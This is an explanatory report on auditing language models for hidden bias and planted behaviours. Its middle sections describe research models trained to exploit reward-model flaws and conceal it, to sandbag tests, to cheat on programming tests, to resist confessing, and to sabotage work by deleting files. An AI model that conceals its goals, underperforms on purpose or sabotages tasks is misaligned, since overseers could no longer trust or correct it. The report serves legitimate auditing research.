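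Synthetic records may get around part of this problem. Rickman had language models write about 400 artificial case notes so that others could repeat the analysis. Gemma again mentioned health more for men, and Llama 3 again showed no significant difference. An outsider without access to a council's records could therefore have found this bias, but would have needed real notes to check whether it appeared there too.

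The study does not establish which models care providers use. Rickman did not test GPT-4o, which Beam said it mostly used for Magic Notes, a tool that summarises recorded conversations rather than written notes. Llama 3 and Gemma produced contrasting results, which shows that results for one model are a poor guide to another. Results may also not carry over to the same model in a different task, since Rickman cites other research that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

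Rickman also did not measure whether the differences changed anyone's care. Social workers also meet people in person, which should correct some false impressions. Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect this to cancel the effect entirely, which seems right, but nobody has yet tested whether biased summaries change decisions about care. A council could test this, because it holds both the notes and the record of what each person received.

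### A thousand emergency cases with 32 labels

Mahmud Omar and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, ran a much larger test with constructed variants. They gave each of 1,000 emergency department cases 32 different patient backgrounds and asked nine language models what to do. The backgrounds included characteristics that changing a patient's name rarely conveys, such as income, housing and sexuality. The team collected more than 1.7 million answers, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

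All nine models sometimes changed their recommendations when only the patient's background changed. They recommended CT or MRI scans more often for high-income patients, and more often advised no further tests for low-income ones. *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a summary from the University of California, San Francisco, reports that the models more often recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. Tzortzatou Nanopoulou (2026) reports in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* that the models advised mental health assessments for some LGBTQIA+ groups about six to seven times more often than the cases warranted.

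The same team later tested GPT-5 on 500 cases with the same kind of labels and found no improvement on GPT-4o (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025, *New Model, Old Risks?*). For several LGBTQIA+ labels, GPT-5 recommended mental health screening in every case, whatever had brought the patient to hospital. GPT-4o had done so in 41% to 73% of cases for comparable groups.

Other tests of later models have had more mixed results. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on written pain cases that varied only the patient's race and sex. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their main panel was significant after correction. Their estimates of pain severity were precise enough to rule out a gap of more than one point on a ten-point scale. Those for opioids were less precise,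 and a smaller study of four models could not rule out gaps of about 20 percentage points.

These findings are compatible because the teams varied different patient characteristics. Young and Matthews tested only race and sex, while many of Omar and colleagues' most striking results concern sexuality, income and housing. A third audit, which Young and Matthews describe, fits this explanation. It found harmful changes in priority when a patient had a psychiatric history or was homeless, but none for race. A hospital that tested only race and sex could reasonably conclude that its model was fair and miss other groups that the model treats differently.

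An auditor also has to know how often a model's answer changes when the request stays the same. In one study that Young and Matthews cite, a clinical model chose a different action in 8.7% of pairs of identical requests. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026) reports that adding demographic details to questions about dental X-rays changed the treatment plan in 9.0% of comparisons for GPT-5.4, 4.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These rates are evidence of bias only to the extent that they exceed how often the same model changes its plan when a question is repeated without changes. Random variation is a less likely explanation for Omar and colleagues' results, because the differences they found consistently favour or burden particular groups.

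### Correcting a system the institution does not control

A deployer that finds a bias with such a test usually cannot retrain the model, so it can only change the inputs or adjust the outputs. The most detailed recent evidence on adjusting outputs comes from education and concerns a conventional predictor rather than a language model. Colleges buy early warning systems that estimate each student's chance of finishing a programme, and advisers contact the students with low scores.

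McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Theatre*, tested six after-the-fact corrections with records from a public college in Ontario. They could not experiment on the vendor's live system, so they built a replica and treated it as closed. They trained the replica on half of the 168,550 student records and kept a quarter for the final test. They can't confirm that the replica's predictions match the vendor's, so the exact figures are only a rough guide to the real system.

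The table shows what happened when they tried to close the gap between domestic and international students. A "missed" student is one the system predicted would succeed, and who therefore never appeared on an adviser's list, but who later dropped out, failed or transferred. Each cell gives the figure for domestic students first.

| Correction | Predictions changed, of 42,138 | Predicted to succeed | Unsuccessful students missed |
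|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.6% / 91.6% | 43.8% / 56.3% |
| One new cut-off for everyone (GetFair) | 942 | 79.4% / 91.6% | 49.9% / 56.4% |
| A separate adjustment for each group (Decoupled) | 0 | 75.6% / 91.6% | 43.8% / 56.3% |
| Relabelling borderline cases (Reject Option) | 1,141 | 71.3% / 92.1% | 38.4% / 58.2% |
| Flipping predictions with high bias scores (MBS) | 76 | 75.6% / 91.2% | 43.8% / 55.1% |
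| Replacing predictions that a stand-in model marks as biased (Bias Mitigation) | 706 | 75.6% / 95.6% | 43.8% / 77.3% |
| Forcing similar success rates (GBCP) | 15,485 | 47.0% / 43.6% | 16.4% / 8.7% |

None of the six was a good solution. GetFair narrowed the gap by missing more domestic students who needed help. GBCP nearly closed it, but only by flagging more than half of all students, including half of the international students who would have succeeded anyway. With 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, that would leave each adviser about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

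Two corrections, Reject Option and Bias Mitigation, widened the gap between international and domestic students. McConvey and colleagues had programmed both to treat the smallest group as disadvantaged, so they favoured international students, whom the system already rated more favourably. When the researchers instead favoured the group with the lower predicted success rate, Reject Option cut the gap from about 16 points to 8.6 but missed more domestic students, and Bias Mitigation had no effect.

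The results for men and women show how a correction can improve a fairness score while making the service worse. The correction, MBS, almost eliminated the gap between men and women in how often the system recognised successful students, by predicting success for nearly everyone. The share of unsuccessful students the system missed rose from 56.1% to 83.7% among women and from 40.6% to 73.4% among men. McConvey and colleagues call this "fairness theatre" and stress that it can happen without anyone intending to deceive.

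They argue that institutions cannot detect such failures because vendors withhold information. That seems too pessimistic for the failures in the table. A college could hold the predictions, group labels and final outcomes the check requires, though it would also need someone able to analyse them. The check works less well for small groups. Only 42 students in the test data were recorded as neither male nor female, too few for a reliable estimate.

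A care summary has no score or cut-off to adjust, so these corrections would not transfer to it directly. A council could instead change its template or ask the vendor to change the prompt. UCSF reports that in the study by Omar and colleagues, prompting reduced bias in 67% of cases for GPT-4o. *EQUITRIAGE* (Young, 2026) tested five models that rank emergency patients, using prompts designed to reduce bias and prompts that hid the patient's gender. The prompts' effects depended on the model, so a prompt that helps may stop helping when the vendor switches models.

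Replacing the model may work better. On Rickman's notes, choosing Llama 3 over Gemma avoided every difference the study could detect. The vendor normally chooses the model, so a council that finds a bias may need a contract that lets it demand a change. The council can then run the same paired notes through the new version to see whether the bias has gone.

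## Experiments in which auditors search for a planted behaviour

An auditor who finds no bias in a real model can't tell whether the model has none or the test missed it. Vohra and Ravikiran partly addressed this by planting known disparities in their triage test, and other researchers do the same with whole models. They train a model to have a hidden tendency, give it to auditors who don't know what it is, and see who finds it. Nobody has a complete list of an ordinary model's hidden behaviours, so planting one is the only way to measure how often an audit misses them.

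Researchers call this kind of experiment an auditing game and the altered model a model organism, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. The auditor does not know what to look for, as in an audit for hidden bias, though most of the planted tendencies are not biases against groups of people.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran the best-known of these experiments and described it in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Developers use programs called reward models to score a language model's answers during training, in place of human raters. Anthropic trained a model to do whatever reward models supposedly score highly, even where users wouldn't want it, and to conceal that it was doing so.

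*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic planted the behaviour. Anthropic trained the model on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models. According to the documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to numbers with unnecessary decimal places and to recipes that contain chocolate. Anthropic then used example answers and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired behaviour, to make the model act on the flaws and hide its reason. Hiding the reason was part of the objective because, under one of the invented flaws, reward models supposedly gave very low scores to any answer that blamed a model's behaviour on faults in its training.

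The flaws are fictional, as *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out, so nobody can tell from the answers alone that the model is exploiting them, even though an auditor might well notice chocolate in a strange recipe.

Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026). Between them, the teams questioned the model, examined its internal activity and searched its training data. The three successful teams had the weights and samples of the training data, while the fourth had no training data. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concludes that success relied heavily on the data.

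A team that noticed the chocolate could search the training documents for the word and find the invented research that explained it. The result therefore doesn't show how much the teams gained from looking inside the model.

The sparse autoencoder used to look inside the model also relied on the data, because Anthropic had trained it on the invented documents. A sparse autoencoder is a program that breaks a model's internal activity into many components, which people then try to label. In the replication, Sheshadri and colleagues used a general-purpose autoencoder instead. They found one component that was active when the model added needless decimals, recommended films or urged users to vote, which suggests a common cause. But the component also responded to chemistry and other technical text, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They say they are unsure whether it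 would have helped a real team.

Two black-box methods had also worked in the original game. When Anthropic had the model write the user's next message, 1.2% of the results revealed something about the reward-model flaws. When it had the model continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person, 11.4% did. Neither method worked on the replica, although it had the same planted objective. The replica's builders had trained it differently and had used comparisons between answers that revealed the objective and answers that didn't to teach it concealment.

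A second game with human auditors, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), removed most of the outside help. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. The auditors could not see the training data, try to identify the original models the suspects came from, or compare suspects with one another. None of ten detection methods reliably identified the sandbagging models, according to Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*. Further training could bring out hidden ability, but *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* warns of false alarms because the training sometimes raised honest models' scores too. These results fit the view that access to training data decided the first game, though sandbagging may just be harder to detect.

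### AuditBench

Each person can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Four teams and one model are also too few to compare methods. Researchers have therefore started to use auditing agents, which are language models that independently plan an investigation, question the audited model and use other tools.

In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent solved the 2025 game in 13% of attempts. Single agents tended to fix on an early idea. When Anthropic ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools (which examine a model's internal activity) and a search tool for the training data were key to solving the game. Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game, so the agent might do worse on a new one.

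AuditBench provides 56 models for testing such agents. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, making four versions of the model for each behaviour. Several of the behaviours would count as hidden biases in a model used by an institution. One model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when someone asks about specific legislation. A third gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treats everyone else normally.

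The four versions come from two ways of planting a behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess it:

- **Planting with documents.** The model trains on 40,000 invented documents that describe researchers observing the behaviour in it.
- **Planting with demonstrations.** The model trains on 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones.
- **Imitation against confession.** An automated interrogator tries to extract confessions. Another model rewrites each confession so that it gives nothing away, and the suspect model trains on the rewritten answers.
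- **Contrast against confession.** The model trains on the rewritten answers as good examples and on the original confessions as bad ones. This makes it more resistant.

The auditing agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. It could always chat with the audited model and set that model's system prompt, and in most tests it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any of them was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on every audited model with every set of tools.

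Three of the black-box tools change the form of the conversation. Prefilling makes the suspect's answer begin with words the auditor chose. User sampling has the suspect write the user's message. Text completion has the suspect continue raw text without the chat format. In the "assisted" versions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts for the agent, runs them and returns the results.

The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and two kinds of steering. Activation oracles are models trained to describe another model's internal activity in words. In steering, the auditor alters the audited model's internal activity while it writes, to push it towards honesty or confession.

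| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted text completion | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques, unassisted | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

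All the white-box tools scored below the three assisted ones. Even with the best tool and ten guesses, the agent missed the planted behaviour 42% of the time.

Results differ greatly between training methods, which these averages don't show. The next table compares ordinary chat with the average of the five white-box tools and with the best black-box tool.

| Planted with | Trained against confession by | White-box tools | Assisted text completion |
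|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat alone | 86.6% |
| Documents | Contrast | 3.5 points worse than chat alone | 82.6% |
| Demonstrations | Imitation | About the same as chat alone (34%) | Modest gain |
| Demonstrations | Contrast | 3.8 points worse than chat alone | At most 2.1 points better than chat alone |

Assisted text completion probably does so well on the document-trained models because they learned their behaviour from plain text, and the tool has them produce plain text. Its overall rate of 58.0% implies only about 31% on the demonstration-trained models. An auditor who doesn't know how a behaviour got into a model can't count on the higher rate found with the document-trained models.

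White-box tools still helped in some cases. With chat alone, the agent identified the bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs on the document-trained, imitation version. A sparse autoencoder raised this to 8. It picked out components related to AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy. Activation oracles raised the number to 14, but assisted prefilling and assisted text completion each reached 15 without access to the weights.

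None of the white-box tools helped the agent find the bias towards Anthropic researchers. With assisted user sampling, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained version and 14 of 16 on the demonstration-trained one. When the suspect model wrote the user's part, it produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. That comparison is essentially a paired test. The agent learned from the tool which attribute to vary, whereas the auditors of hiring models had to choose the attribute themselves.

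Several tools turned up good evidence that the agent failed to use. In one case the autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, which was close to the planted habit of cheating on programming tests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In two thirds of the runs that offered unassisted text completion, the agent never used it. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads. A more capable agent might get more out of the same tools, so the ranking partly reflects Haiku's weaknesses.

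The black-box tools also require more access than many outsiders have. Someone with only a council's login to Magic Notes probably couldn't set the first words of the model's answer or remove the chat format. The developer, or a vendor with suitable access to the model, would have to allow these changes.

### Why the two results differ

The findings from the 2025 game and AuditBench are easier to reconcile than they look, although the game is often taken as evidence for looking inside models and AuditBench seems to be evidence against it.

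The most likely explanation is that the winning teams in 2025 had the training data and the AuditBench agent did not. Anthropic's agent needed both data search and interpretability tools to win the 2025 game, which suggests that evidence from a model's internals is most useful when an auditor can search the training data for what it refers to. Sheshadri and colleagues have released the AuditBench training data, so researchers could test this by giving the agent a tool to search it.

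The training method matters too. Anthropic planted its 2025 objective partly with documents, and AuditBench's white-box tools did best on models trained with documents. The auditors also differed. The 2025 teams were researchers who could follow up a strange finding in their own way, whereas most of the AuditBench agent's white-box tools gave it fixed readings from 50 general prompts.

A later white-box method, the introspection adapter, has done better. Shenoy and colleagues planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of a model and trained a small add-on that makes such copies describe their own behaviour. An AuditBench agent with the adapter succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best earlier white-box tool. The lead may be smaller, because assisted text completion reached 58.0% after the AuditBench team retrained models affected by a fault in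 some of the training data and repeated the experiments. On the replica of the 2025 model, the adapter brought out 16 of the 52 flaws, compared with 2 without it, but never the objective behind them.

### Auditing agents with and without people

All 56 AuditBench models have a planted behaviour, and the agent always makes ten guesses. Its success rate therefore doesn't show how often it would report a planted behaviour in a model that has none. An institution would need to know this when deciding whether to drop a product.

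In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting files, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An auditing agent held about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then had two hours to review the results, and classified all five models correctly.

Working alone, the agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always noted the sabotage by the other two, but this got lost when it combined thousands of conversations into one report and a set of average scores. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Anthropic had not trained these models to hide the sabotage, so the game shows only that the company's audit can catch a fairly obvious problem. The researcher also wasn't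 certain about the harmless models, and gave each a less than 50% chance of being a saboteur.

An earlier Anthropic agent, built to hold hundreds of conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours but also produced many worrying transcripts that a person had to review. So agents can greatly increase the amount of testing, but people still need to read the results.

An agent's findings can also depend on how its operator sets it up. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gave agents extra material, such as transcripts of the suspect model's earlier behaviour, and measured how this changed the suspect's scores for sycophancy, cheating on impossible coding tasks and compliance with harmful instructions. It found that the results can be sensitive to this material. Two auditors using the same agent on the same model could therefore reach different conclusions.

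Companies already use such agents on models with no planted behaviour. In *Gram* (2026), Google DeepMind put Gemini models through 17 simulated jobs that gave them a reason to commit sabotage, and found misbehaviour in about 2–3% of the runs. Nobody can calculate what share of the misbehaviour this audit missed, because the total is unknown.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

The rate at which auditors miss planted behaviours is useful to an institution only if natural behaviours are about as hard to find. There are reasons to think natural ones could be either easier or harder to find.

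Planted behaviours may be too easy to find. Researchers usually add them in a short, concentrated burst of training on one topic, which can leave clear traces in a model's internal activity, whereas a bias from ordinary training comes from many scattered examples. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this problem in AuditBench, and Anthropic concedes that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative. Both still defend the method because they could not measure success without a known answer. The AuditBench team responds to the problem by varying the training, since nobody knows which version is closest to a future commercial model.

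These experiments may also be too hard. A developer has no reason to train a model to deny that it describes women's health needs less often than men's. Careless training can also make an audit artificially difficult. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that one published set of models had learned to answer only "yes" or "no". The models could not explain their answers when an auditor asked, so the audit failed for a reason unlikely to apply to a commercial product.

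Experiments from the second half of 2026 tested how much the planting method matters. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, planted three harmless behaviours, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the behaviours appeared about equally often across methods. In the most realistic method, they worked the behaviour into the model's original training data instead of adding it afterwards.

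Activation oracles identified the behaviour 41.1% of the time on average in the directly trained models, but only 10.8% where it had been part of the original training data. In new models trained on the altered models' answers, the average was 16.3%. Not every tool failed with the realistic method, and the models had only about a billion parameters, so the figures may not apply to commercial products. Still, this is good evidence that white-box tools look better on most planted behaviours than they would on natural ones.

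The strongest results also usually required a copy of the model from before the planting. With such a copy, even grey-box evidence can reveal a lot. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the word probabilities of two versions of a model, and on the 2025 objective it picked out words such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language from another of the invented flaws. A vendor that has tuned an open-weight model could give an auditor both versions, but no clean version exists for a bias that was there from the start. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter illustrates the problem with two AuditBench behaviours, which the model described in 22–26% of answers when they were added after the adapter's training, but in only 8–10% when they were already in the base model.

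Wang and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a hospital's concerns. They used medical exam questions to plant three biases in Llama 3.1 8B. One made the model favour a diagnosis of rheumatoid arthritis for women, another more aggressive treatment for young patients, and the third lower doses for Asian patients. An auditing agent then investigated 163 versions. It found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily.

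White-box tools helped the agent find the race bias, but steering towards honesty made the agent worse at finding the age bias. The agent did best with black-box access when the model's written reasoning openly mentioned the patient's characteristic. Greater realism didn't always make the biases harder to find. One white-box tool revealed less about the gender bias in models that chatted more like the original, but more about the race bias in models that kept more of their medical knowledge.

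The agent had an easier task than a hospital would, because Wang and colleagues first showed it ten answers that contained the bias. The planted biases were also strong. One version with the age bias chose the biased answer in about three quarters of the relevant cases. By comparison, the natural bias Rickman found in Gemma's care summaries was small on average. An agent holding open-ended conversations would probably miss a difference that small, though a paired test can measure it once somebody thinks to compare men with women.

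Some researchers have begun to test their methods on natural behaviours. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use the fact that a model learns a behaviour more easily if it already has a tendency towards it. The auditor trains a small part of the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, does the same with the whole model (or the whole of a small trainable add-on), and compares how strongly the behaviour then appears:

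recovered share = score after training a small part / score after full training

Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, sometimes writes as if it had run code when it has not. Ordinary test questions didn't reveal this, and other researchers had found it only through a very large search for prompts. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the add-on's parameters, the recovered share was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the earlier search had found in the model.

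The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the original model, using examples that were only related to the planted behaviour. Kane and colleagues had chosen these seven partly because they showed their behaviour clearly. An auditor wouldn't need to know what triggers a behaviour, and wouldn't need the weights if the developer offered a suitable service for training the model further. But the auditor would still have to suspect the right kind of behaviour. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

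## Looking inside models whose answers appear fair

A model may pass a paired test because a person's sex or race doesn't affect its answers, or because it affects them only in situations that the test left out. The answers on the test look the same either way, but an auditor with white-box access can try to tell the two cases apart by altering the model's internal activity and checking whether its decision changes.

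### Finding a direction and moving along it

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, it represents every word, or part of a word, as a list of thousands of numbers called activations. The list at the end of the prompt combines information from everything before it, such as an applicant's name and income, and the model produces its answer from that list.

To find a direction for gender, the auditor gives the model many texts about women and many about men, and records the activations at one layer as a list of numbers for each text. The auditor then averages the lists in each set and subtracts the men's average from the women's. If each list had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for women and (1, 1) for men, the direction would be (2, 0). The two sets would then differ, on average, only in the first number.

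Adding this direction to the activations is called steering, and the direction itself is a steering vector:

new activations = old activations + strength × direction

A strength of 1 moves a loan application from (2, 4) to (4, 4), towards "woman", and a strength of −1 moves it to (0, 4), towards "man". If the model denies a loan after either move that it had approved before, its decision is sensitive to that direction.

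The auditor can also remove the gender information by setting every application's first coordinate to the midpoint between the two averages, which is 2 in this example. Applications at (2.5, 4) and (1.2, 4) would both become (2, 4). Both techniques assume the model represents gender along a single line, an assumption that seems to hold for many concepts but not all.

### Credit scores and criminal verdicts

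In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) turned steering into an audit procedure. They tested it on four simulated tasks: credit scoring, criminal verdicts, university admissions and medical exam questions. They used three general models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Ministral) and added a specialised model for law, finance or medicine where one fitted the task.

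They removed explicit mentions of the attribute from the prompts, steered each model in small steps from one end of the direction to the other, and measured how steeply its decisions changed. They also ran ordinary paired tests. With both methods, they found little bias in most models on admissions and medical questions, but the two methods often gave different results on credit scoring and criminal verdicts.

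The credit test used 1,000 German loan profiles. Changing the stated gender altered Llama's predictions of bad credit by only 0.7 points. With steering, the figure was 5.1 points, and the model rated men as the worse credit risk. To check whether the larger figure reflected a real risk of bias, Cyberey and colleagues replaced the stated gender with first names. In the table, a negative number means the model predicted bad credit more often for men.

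| Model | Stated gender | Names given almost only to one sex | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral 8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3 8B (finance) | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

For Llama and the finance model, steering correctly pointed to a bias that the stated-gender test had missed. But the name test needs only black-box access, so an outsider who had started with names would also have found the bias. Steering did isolate gender better, since it barely changed how much the models relied on factors such as credit history, while adding names changed this somewhat more.

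The results for criminal verdicts are less convincing. The models read a defendant's statement in either African American or mainstream White English and decided whether to convict. For Saul-7B, a legal model, changing the dialect made a difference of 2.9 points, while steering made a difference of 19.7. The steering effect fell to 4.6 points when the race direction came from a different set of texts. It also depends on how the auditor scales the steering, so 19.7 points does not mean 20 extra convictions per hundred defendants.

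When the prompt stated the defendant's race, all four models convicted Black defendants less often, by 6 to 15 points, the opposite of what steering had suggested. Cyberey and colleagues see this as evidence that black-box tests are unreliable. It could equally mean that the models respond differently to dialect and to a stated race. If so, both results are real, and a single steering figure does not show the difference.

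### A mortgage model with equal approvals

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) studied Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model that passed their paired test almost perfectly. They work at the Bank of England, though the paper does not represent its views. They gave the model 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. It approved 27.3% of applicants with White-sounding names and 27.1% of those with Black-sounding names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, with 12 favouring the White-sounding name and 10 the Black-sounding name.

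Inside the model, the average difference between the two groups grew from layer to layer and then almost disappeared in the last one. Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model retains information about race but suppresses its influence on the answer.

To see whether this information could affect decisions, they took 32 approved applicants with White-sounding names and steered the model towards the average for Black-sounding names. In some of the middle layers, the strongest steering turned nearly all the approvals into denials. Steering towards the White average rarely turned denials into approvals for applicants with Black-sounding names. Qwen2.5 14B showed the opposite asymmetry, with steering mostly changing decisions about applicants with Black-sounding names. Llama 3.1 8B gave no reliable result because steering made its output incoherent.

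A paired test could not have revealed this asymmetry, but what it means for applicants is unclear. The average difference between the groups was about 1% of the size of the activations. The strongest steering added 40 times that difference, or roughly 40% of their size, which is far more than a change of name would cause. Steering with the difference between two sets of names from the same race had much less effect, but those differences were also smaller, so the comparison doesn't rule out that any large enough disturbance produces denials. Steering with equal force in a random direction would have been a better check.

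Tripathy and Buckmann also found that the model's fairness was easy to undo. They had another model search for instructions that would disadvantage applicants with Black-sounding names without mentioning race. It found some, though their effect varied greatly between runs. Retraining a tiny fraction of the parameters also worked, but this training directly rewarded the model for denying those applicants. The retraining result therefore shows that the model can still distinguish the names, which is probably true of any capable model.

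A different black-box test can expose bias in a model that passes a name test. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) used 8,373 real US mortgage applications that lenders had denied. They gave four small open models each application twice, once with its original neighbourhood and once with a mostly White neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. Llama 3.1 8B, which had treated names equally in Tripathy and Buckmann's test, denied the minority-neighbourhood version 12 percentage points more often on average.

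Mistral 7B denied both versions at nearly the same rate but gave different reasons. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, it cited "Other" as a reason in 51.3% of denials, compared with 7.7% for the matched White neighbourhoods. An applicant can't correct or dispute "Other". An auditor who counted only approvals would have missed the difference in reasons, even though it was visible in the output. The prompts contained no credit scores, which may have made the models rely more on the neighbourhood than they would with a full application.

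### Realistic details and instructions against bias

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a paired test can give false reassurance. Karvonen and Marks gave seven models just over 100 real IT résumés under names that suggested different races and sexes. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With simple prompts, the models showed almost no racial gap. They then added a company name, Meta, the job locations, and a description of the company's culture from its careers page.

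The table gives the racial gap in interview rates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. A negative number means the model favoured Black candidates.

| Model | Simple prompt | With Meta's details | With Meta's details and internal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | −0.5 | −2.1 | +0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | +0.7 | −10.3 | −0.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.5 | −3.8 | −0.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −1.9 | −11.6 | +0.6 |
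| Claude Sonnet 4 | −1.1 | −8.9 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.5 | −8.4 | not tested |
| GPT-4o | −1.1 | −6.6 | not tested |

The models also tended to favour women, though usually by a smaller margin. Gemini still interviewed Black candidates 10.8 points more often when the instruction warned against favouring historically disadvantaged groups. The gaps persisted when the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's description. Because every prompt contained an instruction, the results do not show how large the gaps would have been without one.

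Part of the increase may have occurred because a model that accepts nearly everyone has little room to discriminate. Mistral's interview rate was 87% with the simple prompt and 40% with Meta's details. But this does not explain the whole increase. Under one instruction, GPT-4o's interview rate fell only from 69% to 61%, while its racial gap grew from 0.5 to 7.1 points.

Asking models to explain their reasoning before deciding reduced the racial gap to less than four points, but the gap grew again when the prompt asked for only the top 10% of candidates. The explanations did not reveal the bias. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision on 63 résumés when the candidate's race or sex changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either.

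Other studies have found instructions unreliable. Agarwal and colleagues told their mortgage models to disregard the neighbourhood, which cut Llama's average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points but raised Qwen's from 4.1 to 4.6. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two prompts against gender bias in hiring, and neither consistently reduced it.

For the internal correction, Karvonen and Marks used a separate set of invented scenarios to find directions for race and gender inside the models. They then shifted the models' representation of every candidate to the midpoint on both directions, at every layer. This nearly eliminated the racial gaps, even when the only clue to race was membership of a historically Black college's alumni network. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

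The correction also had the side effect of raising Gemma 3 12B's interview rates, from 48% for White candidates and 59% for Black candidates to 67% for both. An employer would need to check whether the additional candidates were suitable. The correction requires access to a model's weights, so Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to the four open models.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, reused the résumés on seven models, including the newer GPT-4.1 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They found gaps of about 3 to 5 points, again in favour of Black and female candidates, which the models rarely acknowledged in their reasoning. Their method also partly solves the problem of choosing what to vary, because a language model reads a few résumés and proposes attributes to test. This revealed a preference for Spanish speakers in one model. But the method uses only inputs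 and outputs by design, and they did not test the internal correction, although Karvonen and Marks had corrected two of the seven models. The newest models whose internals were examined in any of the three white-box studies are the Gemma 3 models, from 2025.

### Whether a suppressed association counts as bias

One side of the dispute holds that only outputs affect people. A model has to associate names with groups to understand ordinary text, and this side argues that the association becomes discrimination only if it changes how the model treats someone.

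*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) offers some support. The study tested eight recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, with Chilean surnames that suggest different social classes. When Gemini 3.6 Flash guessed people's schools and universities from their surnames, the probability it gave to high status was 62 points higher for elite surnames than for common ones. When it scored otherwise identical candidates, the difference was 0.01 points. Across the models, stronger associations did not reliably go with larger effects on decisions, although eight models are too few to rule out a relationship. The study also measured the associations through the models' answers, so it does not directly test what activations can predict.

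The other side argues that a suppressed association can resurface when someone changes the prompt or retrains the model. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, gave three open models neutral sentences, such as one about a friend who is a nurse. They found that the models' activations were related to the gender the models assigned when continuing the text. Further training made the text less stereotyped, but the associations remained in the activations.

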